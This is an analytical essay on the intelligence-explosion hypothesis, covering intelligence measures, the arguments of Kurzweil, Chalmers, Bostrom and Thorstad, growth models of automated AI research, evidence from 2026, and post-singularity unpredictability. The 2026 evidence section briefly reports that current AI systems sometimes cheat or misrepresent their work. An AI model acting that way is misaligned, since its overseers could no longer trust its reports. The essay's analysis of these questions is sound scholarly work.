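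Υ gives every agent a single number, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The value of K also depends on the reference machine, in effect the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter concede that a different reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, though they expect little effect among highly intelligent machines. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification.

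Υ has a maximum, so it can't become infinite in an intelligence explosion. The maximum belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward and that no real computer could run. Υ may not even rise much, because an environment that takes 30 more bits to describe counts about a billionth as much towards it. A machine could become vastly better at something as complicated as AI research while its Υ hardly rose. Hutter allows for this, saying that a tiny lead in Υ might decide which agents survive or hold power.

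Legg and Hutter deliberately leave efficiency out of their definition. They say that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chollet makes efficiency central, though he means efficiency in learning. He regards skill as a product of intelligence, but one that developers can also produce with enough data. For example, OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it.

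For Chollet, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. This captures how efficiently a system learns, which test scores miss, but it leaves out what the system can already do. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes the same point about a related measure, the useful structure a system acquires per unit of energy it uses for learning. A system that no longer learns has an efficiency of zero, although its intelligence isn't zero. A machine that had learned slowly, from a great deal of practice, but could now design better AI than any human would score badly on Chollet's measure, and it could still start an intelligence explosion. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's practical test, a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI,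 risks measuring aptitude for one class of puzzles instead of general intelligence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is how long it takes skilled humans. A system with an eight-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as intelligent as one with a four-hour horizon. The benchmark's longest tasks take 16 hours, so it can't measure much longer horizons. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would show only that a system never failed at the kind of routine computer work in the benchmark. The system might still be uncreative or unable to keep learning.

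The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on many more tests. Epoch AI, a research institute, compiles it from 41 benchmarks because AI systems soon approach full marks on any single one. The statistical model behind it rates an AI model as more capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark as more difficult if capable models do badly on it. Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same gap would have been 67%.

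Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless but differences can be compared, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the statistical model's assumptions determine the spacing between scores. It says the same is true of IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

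The ECI and METR's time horizon repeat the chess problem for AI as a whole. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the ECI's method, finds that AI capability has risen in a straight line. But when Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 represent four doublings, a sixteenfold increase. Neither description is wrong, but we can't tell from them whether intelligence itself is growing linearly or exponentially.

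Several recent models of an intelligence explosion avoid the problem by defining A as computational efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing power can do. Ratios then have a plain meaning, because doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But Ord objects that this models a "labour explosion", in which the researchers multiply without becoming smarter. He considers it a lower bound on what might happen, since those researchers could also try to make their successors smarter. He also doubts that unlimited computing power would make today's kinds of AI good at everything. Much of their recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and their performance may level off where no such check exists.

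### Speed and intelligence

A labour explosion can also come from making the same researchers think faster. Hutter distinguishes a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, in which intelligence rises rapidly to far beyond the human level. More speed does not always bring more intelligence. In noughts and crosses, for example, perfect play is easy to learn, and a player who has learned it cannot improve by thinking faster. Walsh makes the same point with Vinge's example of a dog, which would be unlikely to play chess however fast it thought.

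To picture a speed explosion, Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world, running on computers that become faster. If the programs and their surroundings speed up equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because their clocks, conversations and thoughts all speed up together. They could detect the change only by looking out at the real world, which would seem to slow down. At a millionfold speed-up, a year of their history would take about half a minute of ours, and people outside would see a society changing too fast to follow.

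Growth in Solomonoff's example also looks different to the AI systems and to humans. His AI systems double the speed of computers after every two years of work, as measured by their own clocks. Growth on those clocks is exponential and never reaches infinity, but on human clocks infinitely many doublings fit into four years. So the shape of growth depends on the clock as well as on the scale for intelligence, and the mathematical singularity in this example exists only on human clocks.

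Hutter also argues that perhaps nobody would observe an intelligence explosion. Insiders would feel that life was progressing at its usual pace. Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they would fall further behind. Eventually they might see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. He asks in what sense intelligence would then have exploded.

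This doesn't rule out an explosion, because people can measure things they don't experience. They could give the programs harder and harder problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of an enormous number, with no time limit. If the faster programs solved problems that the slower ones could never solve, rather than only finishing sooner, they would have gained something besides speed. Hutter expects communication between the two worlds to become impossible after a brief period, but the test could at least detect the beginning of an explosion.

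The boundary between speed and intelligence is less clear in practice, as Hutter acknowledges. Many AI programs give better answers the longer they run, so a faster computer leads to better decisions by a given deadline. Others stop improving after a while. If only the agent speeds up, it can think more about each thing it observes, but there may be a limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. The distinction may matter less for the feedback loop in AI research than it does to philosophers, because speed alone shortens each round of the loop, at least when the round consists of thinking rather than waiting for experiments or chips.

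### Whether one dimension is enough

Chollet has a deeper objection to a single scale. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so one can speak of general fitness and measure it with a set of tests. But a very fit person isn't fit for every environment, and would die quickly on Venus. He thinks human intelligence is general in the same limited way. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple computer rule at finding the longest route. They can handle shapes in two or three dimensions but not in four.

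Chollet also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which says that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method can be better only for some range of problems. As he acknowledges, the theorem weights all conceivable problems equally, and the problems that arise in our universe are a small and orderly selection. So the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that is better at everything people care about. Chollet concludes that intelligence is always relative to a particular range of tasks and that universal intelligence is an unsound goal. But he accepts that people might build systems that learn more efficiently than humans across the human range, or that have a wider range. His objection is therefore a much stronger argument against an absolute scale like Υ than against superintelligence.

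Benchmark results provide some evidence that intelligence has several dimensions. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* places humans and AI models on one scale, then calls this "arguably quite objectionable". Some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI models, so no single order of difficulty suits both. The post therefore tries a version with four separate abilities.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that it requires growth only in the abilities that drive AI research, which a machine could have without being able to write a good novel. Those abilities are also easier to measure than intelligence as a whole, because we can compare the machine's research with what human teams produce in a given time. The philosopher David Chalmers similarly avoids having to define intelligence. As Hutter summarises him, many abilities are correlated with intelligence,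 and if those abilities explode, intelligence might explode with them.

The reply works for the feedback loop, though AI research itself requires many abilities, and only evidence can show how far improving one of them helps the whole. The further step to superintelligence is harder to support. In the 1970s many people thought a machine would need planning, learning and most of the rest of human reasoning to play chess at the highest level, because human players use all of these. Deep Blue needed none of them, and Chollet notes that neither the program nor what its makers had learned was of use beyond similar board games. A machine can therefore have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. AI research differs from chess in that it produces better AI, so a machine that excelled at it could try to build the abilities it lacked. It would still need a way to tell whether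 it had succeeded, which is hardest for tasks whose answers nobody can easily check.

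## Whether a singularity will occur

An intelligence explosion requires self-improvement to keep speeding up until AI systems are far more capable than people, but it doesn't require anything to become infinite. There are two main arguments that something like this will happen. Kurzweil extends a historical trend, while Chalmers and Bostrom reason from what machines could do once they design other machines.

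### Extrapolating past acceleration

Kurzweil's argument has three premises: that technological progress has been accelerating for a very long time, that the acceleration will continue for at least several more decades, and that if it does, technology will become powerful enough to transform human life, including human minds and bodies.

The first premise is fairly secure, at least for computing. The argument depends mostly on the second, which the past trend can't establish. The physicist Theodore Modis replied to Kurzweil that a logistic curve fits the same data. Suppose one technology improves exponentially at 10% a year, while another starts at the same level and almost the same rate but has a ceiling 100 times higher than its starting level. After 20 years the first has improved 7.4-fold and the second 6.9-fold, and few historical records are accurate enough to show the difference. After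 a century the first has improved 22,000-fold and the second almost 100-fold.

Kurzweil accepted that individual technologies follow S-shaped curves, but argued that the overall trend continues because another technology takes over when one reaches its limits, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits from single transistors. This has happened several times in computing, but it doesn't follow that a successor will always be available. When world population growth slowed, nothing took over to sustain the trend. A contributor to Hanson's 1998 debate also noticed that forecasters had moved from population to energy use, then to space travel, then to computing, each time choosing whatever was growing fastest. Trends chosen this way will often be about to slow down.

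There are signs that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is ending. Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Many of the forecasters he cites expect the doubling to end in the 2020s, and most of the others think it already has. Extrapolation therefore gives some reason to expect progress to continue for a while, but little reason to expect it to keep accelerating to any particular level. A stronger argument would need to identify a mechanism that keeps the acceleration going.

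### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Good's intelligence explosion has such a mechanism, and in 2010 Chalmers divided Good's argument into premises:

1. There will be AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+, a machine more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++, a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

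Each premise is conditional on the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters, which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. Examples include nuclear war, a shortage of chips, a lack of interest and an effective ban. This condition makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, because all three premises could be true even if governments banned the research and AI++ never arrived.

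Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants human-level AI for the sake of argument. The step from there to AI+ is plausible if people create AI by a method they can extend, such as training larger models. Most of the dispute is about the step to AI++, for which Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis" that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. After 73 generations the machines are a thousand times as intelligent as the original designers, if such a ratio is meaningful. Whether this counts as "soon" depends on the generation time. It takes 73 years at one generation a year, and about six years at one a month.

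Small departures from proportionality make a large difference. Suppose the first generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, and each later generation's percentage gain is nine-tenths of the previous one, so the next gains are 9%, 8.1%, and so on. The machines then never become three times as intelligent as the original designers.

Chalmers defends proportionality by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He takes the difference in their design abilities to be relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that proportionality would last through many generations. He also objects that Chalmers has switched from intelligence to design ability. The two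 can come apart, according to Thorstad, because Turing was far better at designing intelligent machines than many people of his day who surpassed him in intelligence.

Chalmers could avoid the second objection by talking about design ability throughout. Thorstad answers that Turing's machines may have had no design ability, and if so, the example would be no evidence about how design ability passes from one generation to the next. He was right about the machines of the 1940s. Today's AI systems clearly have some design ability, so researchers can now study how it passes between generations directly instead of arguing from Turing. But the objection that one early success can't establish a lasting pattern still applies to anything they find.

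### Bostrom's ratio

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the proportionality thesis with a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Suppose a system does its own design work, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, dI/dt is proportional to I², so the growth exponent p is 2 and growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months.

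Bostrom cites the history of computing as evidence that recalcitrance falls. If capacity doubles every 18 months while the effort stays roughly constant, the effort per unit of capacity must halve with each doubling. Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant. Economists have found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry maintained Moore's law only by putting in far more labour and capital.

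This correction weakens Bostrom's case less than Thorstad suggests. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. If the effort rose 18-fold in that time, the effort needed to add one more transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000. In Bostrom's formula, this gives a p of about 1.8 instead of 2, so growth is still hyperbolic. Ideas can become much harder to find without preventing an explosion, because each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones together.

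Thorstad's other objection is stronger because it concerns whether transistor counts measure intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence follows the same pattern, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than any exponential.

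A defender can correctly reply that linear gains in chess ratings are exponential gains in the odds of winning, so performance scores don't show how fast intelligence has grown. But this doesn't help Bostrom, who also needs a measure of intelligence that has been doubling.

Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. A machine might improve by absorbing the entire Library of Congress, by running on more hardware, or through a single clever insight about software. Thorstad agrees that more data and hardware would help, but sees no reason to think they would produce a superintelligence. He thinks the appeal to a single insight does little more than restate the hope it is supposed to justify. All three could improve AI for a time, but an explosion also requires improvements to continue after the easy ones have been made.

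### Smarter engineers and harder problems

In the 1998 debate, Hanson said that some people imagine self-improvement as a single engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, with the task staying equally hard. If the first round takes 100 days, each later round takes about 1% less time than the one before, and the engineer completes infinitely many rounds in about 28 years.

Hanson objected that the engineer would make the easiest improvements first. If every 1% gain makes the next task 2% harder, each round takes about 1% longer than the one before. If every 1% gain makes the next task only 0.5% harder, the rounds still get shorter and the explosion still happens, though it takes 55 years. Hanson's objection therefore rules out an explosion only if the task gets harder faster than the engineer gets better at it.

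In Hanson's examples, further progress became harder as people became more capable. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating, and for decades computers made engineers more capable without speeding up Moore's law. Thorstad adds examples from drug development and agriculture. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the most easily fooled fish are caught first. Artificial researchers would also have to work on the harder problems that remain.

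In these fields, however, the products didn't do the research. A better drug can't discover the next drug, so firms could only respond to rising difficulty by hiring more people and spending more money. If AI systems did AI research, every improvement would also enlarge or improve the workforce. That workforce might still grow too slowly to offset the rising difficulty, and researchers have tried to estimate whether it would.

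### A model of AI research

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, bring these estimates together. Their co-authors include university researchers and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research. They concentrate on an explosion driven by software alone, because AI companies can put better software to use almost immediately, while better chips usually take years to build. They take the following equation from the economics of innovation:

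dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The number λ measures how strongly progress responds to labour. It is 1 if doubling labour doubles the speed of progress, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The number β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and labour is fixed, each doubling of A takes twice as long as the one before.

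While humans do the research, E grows only as companies hire people. Under full automation it depends on A. If A measures computational efficiency, the number of automated researchers is proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, that is, when the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1.

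A might instead measure how efficiently developers can train a system of a given ability. An increase in A then makes researchers more capable rather than more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that this is worth as much as a proportional increase in their number, but acknowledge that the assumption is questionable.

Their central values are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. These give a p of 1.39, and r is also about 1.39 because β is close to 1. Each doubling of A then takes 76% as long as the previous one. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Nine doublings would take about 17 months, multiply A by 512 and make progress more than ten times as fast as at the start. In the formula, A becomes infinite after 19 months, but Chan and colleagues regard that as impossible because researchers must solve some problems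 in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

### How reliable the estimates are

The values come from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who compared past progress in three subfields of AI with growth in the number of people who had published papers in each, a proxy for the research workforce. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. If the statistical model is right, each interval has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade instead of accelerating.

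Li and colleagues illustrated what this uncertainty means for timing by fitting a probability distribution to the first interval. The distribution gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the formula to reach infinity is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. These percentages add no evidence to the original interval, but they show that a small error in r matters much more when r is close to 1.

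The value of λ is a further reason for caution. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. One possible explanation is that computing power grew along with the workforce, and some of the gains attributed to researchers came from bigger computers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high. Some software improvements do depend on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large training runs much more than small ones.

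Other omissions could make r look too low. Most estimates ignore improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat having better researchers as equivalent to having more of them, though even very many mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Counting authors could bias the result in either direction. Economists have tested equations of this kind mainly on growth of a few percent a year, not on a workforce that multiplies within months.

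Even if r is 1.39, that doesn't establish the claim Thorstad argues against, which is that a long period of accelerating growth will end with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, count years of advances compressed into months or less as an intelligence explosion. Running 512 times as many researchers is also not the same as having a researcher 512 times as intelligent. And r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, though nobody knows whether that would happen before or after nine doublings.

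### What could hold the feedback back

The equation leaves out computing power for simplicity, but researchers need it to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, that OpenAI's computers can generate each day by the about 500,000 that a model produces in doing a day's research work. The true number could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. All these researchers would have to share the computers available for experiments.

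How serious this is depends on how big the experiments have to be. Suppose testing an idea takes an experiment one hundredth the size of the largest training run, and a company has enough chips for 500 such experiments a year. Better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also lets the company train a more powerful model on the same chips, and the experiments have to grow with that model. The company can still run only 500 a year, even with millions of automated researchers proposing ideas. Chan and colleagues report a 2025 study by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, whose limited data suggest that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in this way.

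It is unclear whether the condition holds. Researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and automated researchers might learn to do this better. But ideas that work only at large scale, as the transformer largely does, are hard to recognise in small experiments. The historical data can't settle the question, because labour and computing power grew together.

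Tasks that resist automation could also slow the whole process down. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. That limit assumes the share is fixed, and it rises to a hundredfold if automation spreads to 99% of the process. Davidson and co-authors (2026) model software and hardware research together and find that an explosion is possible in principle despite such bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough. They don't show that it will, and there is little evidence on which tasks will remain difficult to automate.

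Data could be another constraint, because the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers now have models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. This method should suit much of AI research, where a system can change a program and measure whether it improves. It would be slower in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment. The feedback could therefore accelerate AI research more than some other sciences.

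Some steps take time; the largest training runs, for example, can last three months or more. Such delays rule out a finite-time singularity, but not very fast growth. In the delayed model of Li and colleagues, with an r of 1.39 and a three-month delay, A is eventually squared about every six months. A hundredfold improvement would become ten-thousandfold in that time.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that the time needed for experiments limits how much intelligence can speed up discovery. He simulated agents that search for useful hypotheses by testing them one at a time. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best available hypothesis, but its tests take just as long. An agent that chose the best available hypothesis 90% of the time, and a random one otherwise, finished 1.8 to 8.9 times as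 fast as an agent that chose the best one 10% of the time. When tests took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed almost 100 times as long to finish.

These limits follow largely from how Luuk set up the simulation. His agents can't invent a more informative test, run several tests at once or replace a physical experiment with a calculation, all of which real researchers do. The simulation supports the narrower claim that choosing better experiments can't remove the time they take. Luuk accepts that this constraint is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most research on AI software. The simulation is therefore a better argument against a superintelligence developing new physical technologies within days than against rapid progress in AI software.

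### Evidence from 2026

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. According to Anthropic, AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research, and a company can produce much more code without having better ideas. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index comes closer to what the model requires. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that AI systems carry out with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

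Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the index relies on AI assessments of AI work. Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the research went. AI may have taken over the easiest quarter of the work, while progress still depends on how quickly the rest gets done.

Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This figure measures activity, so an agent that spends a day on a useless idea counts as much as one that finds an improvement. OpenAI also acknowledged that its computing power had increased and that the work still depended on human steering.

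The growing length of tasks that AI systems can complete suggests that automation will go much further. METR's time horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled about every three. Chan and colleagues tentatively project that, if this continues, AI systems will be able to complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Modis's objection to Kurzweil applies here too, since a few years of rapid growth can't show where the growth will stop. Current systems still sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some OpenAI debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

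None of these measures isolates the feedback that an explosion depends on. AI companies have also been buying more chips, so AI could progress quickly even if it contributed nothing to its own development. *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (Tom Cunningham and co-authors, 2026) addresses this by defining acceleration as self-sustaining if AI systems can keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power for training or other outside inputs. Chan and colleagues cite this analysis and conclude that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion, although gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. To measure the distance to that threshold more accurately, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Much of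 that information is available only inside the companies.

### Whether anyone would notice

If the feedback did become self-sustaining, acceleration might be hard to distinguish from steady progress at first. Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer with almost ideal information would take to tell which was happening, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction. The observer sees every improvement in their random model, and knows how often improvements arrived at the start and how much the pace would increase if progress were accelerating.

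With improvements of 10% each and the central values of Chan and colleagues, the average wait shrinks by less than 4% after each improvement. Individual waits vary far more than that, so the acceleration becomes apparent only after many improvements. The formula that Li and colleagues derived for small improvements puts the number needed at about 29, and their exact calculation gives 30. After 30 improvements, A has risen about 17-fold. The table shows how the result depends on the size of the improvements. Its last column gives the average time left before the formula reaches infinity.

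| Each improvement multiplies A by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 1.1 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that these are illustrations, not forecasts, but the pattern is still informative. If progress comes in many small steps, an ideal observer can recognise the acceleration while most of the time is still left, but if it comes in a few large breakthroughs, the explosion is almost over before the observer has enough evidence to recognise it.

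Even someone who recognised the acceleration couldn't predict its timing precisely, because the relative uncertainty in this model never shrinks. If each improvement doubles A, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but there is a 5% chance that it is less than 2.1 times the doubling time. Someone who needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready would therefore have to start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues start their calculation at 4.5 months, so in this model it would already be too late for such a plan when full automation began.

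Real observers would have less information. If they didn't know the original pace, they would need about 1.6 times as many improvements, according to an estimate that Li and colleagues have not proved. If they didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number would be enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks the same as none. They would also have trouble deciding what to count. For example, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model, and three were withdrawn a day later because of a sign error.

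## The singularity as a limit on prediction

Bostrom's third claim, unpredictability, is about the world after superintelligence arrives, not about when it will arrive. Vinge stated this claim most strongly when Kelly asked him, in *Singular Visionary* (1995), what a singularity would mean for a culture. Vinge repeated his prediction that superhuman machines would end the human era, and he called this a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". Read literally, that reason conflicts with his prediction. His 1993 essay has the same problem.

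### The goldfish and the black hole

In *The Singularity With Vernor Vinge* (2012), an interview, Vinge said that past inventions had consequences nobody expected, but that people could understand them once they came. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain the same world to a goldfish. Vinge thought that superhuman intelligence would put people in the goldfish's position. He thought of the word "singularity" because only a few types of information can get out of a black hole.

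The black hole is a less helpful comparison than it seems. Not even light can escape from inside one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes*, so an outsider's view is blocked by the edge, called the event horizon, and not by the singularity at the center. Physicists outside can still measure the black hole's mass, spin and electric charge. They can also use general relativity to calculate much of what would happen to someone who fell in, at least until that person got close to the singularity, where the theory breaks down. So they can predict events that they could never observe. The future can't be observed yet either, but whether it can be predicted depends on whether anyone has a theory that still works there, not on anything like an event horizon.

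The Twain example also supports Vinge's claim less than he wanted. Twain would have understood a smartphone after a short explanation, but he could not have predicted one. His world and ours are on the same side of Vinge's divide, yet he could not have foreseen a great deal of ours. Understanding something is different from predicting it, and Vinge's word "unknowable" can mean that either is impossible.

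### Strong and weak unpredictability

Strong unpredictability is the claim that we can know nothing useful about the world after superintelligence. Weak unpredictability is the claim that predicting such a world is much harder than predicting the ordinary future, but not impossible.

Commenting on Vinge's idea in the 1998 debate, the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very probable. Nielsen concluded that an event is predictable to some degree if we have reason to think some outcomes more likely than others.

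By this standard, strong unpredictability is an extreme claim, because a single reason to favour one outcome refutes it. Nielsen thought the claim "ridiculous", if only because the laws of physics rule out some outcomes.

The claim is also hard to express in probabilities. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the aftermath divides it into two outcomes, human survival and extinction, and gives each a probability of 1/2. Someone equally ignorant might list three outcomes and give each 1/3: humanity survives and governs itself, humanity survives under the rule of machines, or humanity dies out. The probability of survival is then 2/3. The two answers are inconsistent, and someone who knows nothing has no basis for choosing between the lists. A defender of strong unpredictability would do better to say that no probabilities are justified. That position is consistent, but it requires giving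 up a great deal.

### Bostrom's objection

Bostrom pointed out how much. Strong unpredictability says not only that people happen to know little about the aftermath but that they cannot know more. If that were so, he argued, there would be no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could anticipate what present actions would do to the world beyond it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

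1. If strong unpredictability is true, nobody living before the singularity can know anything useful about the world after it.
2. Anyone with good reason to think that a present act would improve that world knows something useful about it, namely how it depends on the act.
3. So, if strong unpredictability is true, nobody has good reason to think that any present act would make that world better or worse.
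4. Plans to improve that world require a reason of this kind, and warnings and hopes about it require some other useful knowledge of it.
5. So, if strong unpredictability is true, all such plans, warnings and hopes are baseless.

This argument rules out holding strong unpredictability while also giving advice. It doesn't prove that strong unpredictability is false, since someone could accept the conclusion and stop talking about the aftermath. But Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and in the 1998 debate he said that if the transition were slow, speculating about what superhumans might be like would be "a matter of life and death". Neither the subtitle nor the remark makes sense if nothing useful can be known about superhumans.

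The objection applies equally to optimists and pessimists. Someone who predicts that superintelligent machines would kill everyone claims to know something about the aftermath, and so does someone who predicts that they would cure ageing. An engineer who proposes to give the first superintelligence kind motives must believe that its motives will affect what happens later. If strong unpredictability is true, none of them has any basis for these beliefs.

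Strong unpredictability does not affect claims about the period before the singularity. It is compatible with forecasts that AI will put programmers out of work first or that two countries will race to build it, and with the forecast that a singularity will happen.

One argument for caution also survives, because it relies on a dislike of the unknown rather than on a prediction. A family offered a sealed box in exchange for their house can refuse without knowing what is in the box. Similarly, someone who thinks the present world is good enough could oppose building superintelligence because nobody knows what would follow. But a family whose house was on fire might reasonably take the box, and someone dying of an incurable disease might feel the same about superintelligence. Strong unpredictability is not evidence for either side.

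The objection doesn't apply to weak unpredictability because the first step no longer holds. A doctor can't predict how a patient's next twenty years will go, but she can know that giving up smoking would improve them on average. A plan can be justified because it makes a good outcome somewhat more likely, even if almost everything else about the outcome is unknown.

Still, weak unpredictability makes detailed plans much less reliable. Consider a plan that works only if five predictions are all correct. If each independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the plan has a 59% chance of working. If the chance for each drops to 60%, the plan's chance drops to 8%, while a plan that relies on only one such prediction has a 60% chance. So people who believe in weak unpredictability can still plan, but they should prefer plans that depend on few predictions.

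### What the goldfish lacks

Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison, which assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence and that each cannot understand those far enough above it. He thought instead that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems incapable of abstract thought about anything. Humans have a general ability to form and communicate abstract ideas, as well as whole sciences about how minds work. He saw little reason to think that a more capable mind would use concepts that nobody could explain to us. Individuals can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand and manage things that none of their members could alone.

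Hanson went too far when he wrote that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything people cared to explain to them in enough detail. The programs of 1998 could store such explanations and draw simple conclusions from them, which is less than "understand" usually means. But his main point doesn't depend on this claim. If the ability to think abstractly is what matters, a superintelligence could be as far above humans as humans are above goldfish and still not be incomprehensible to them in the way humans are to goldfish.

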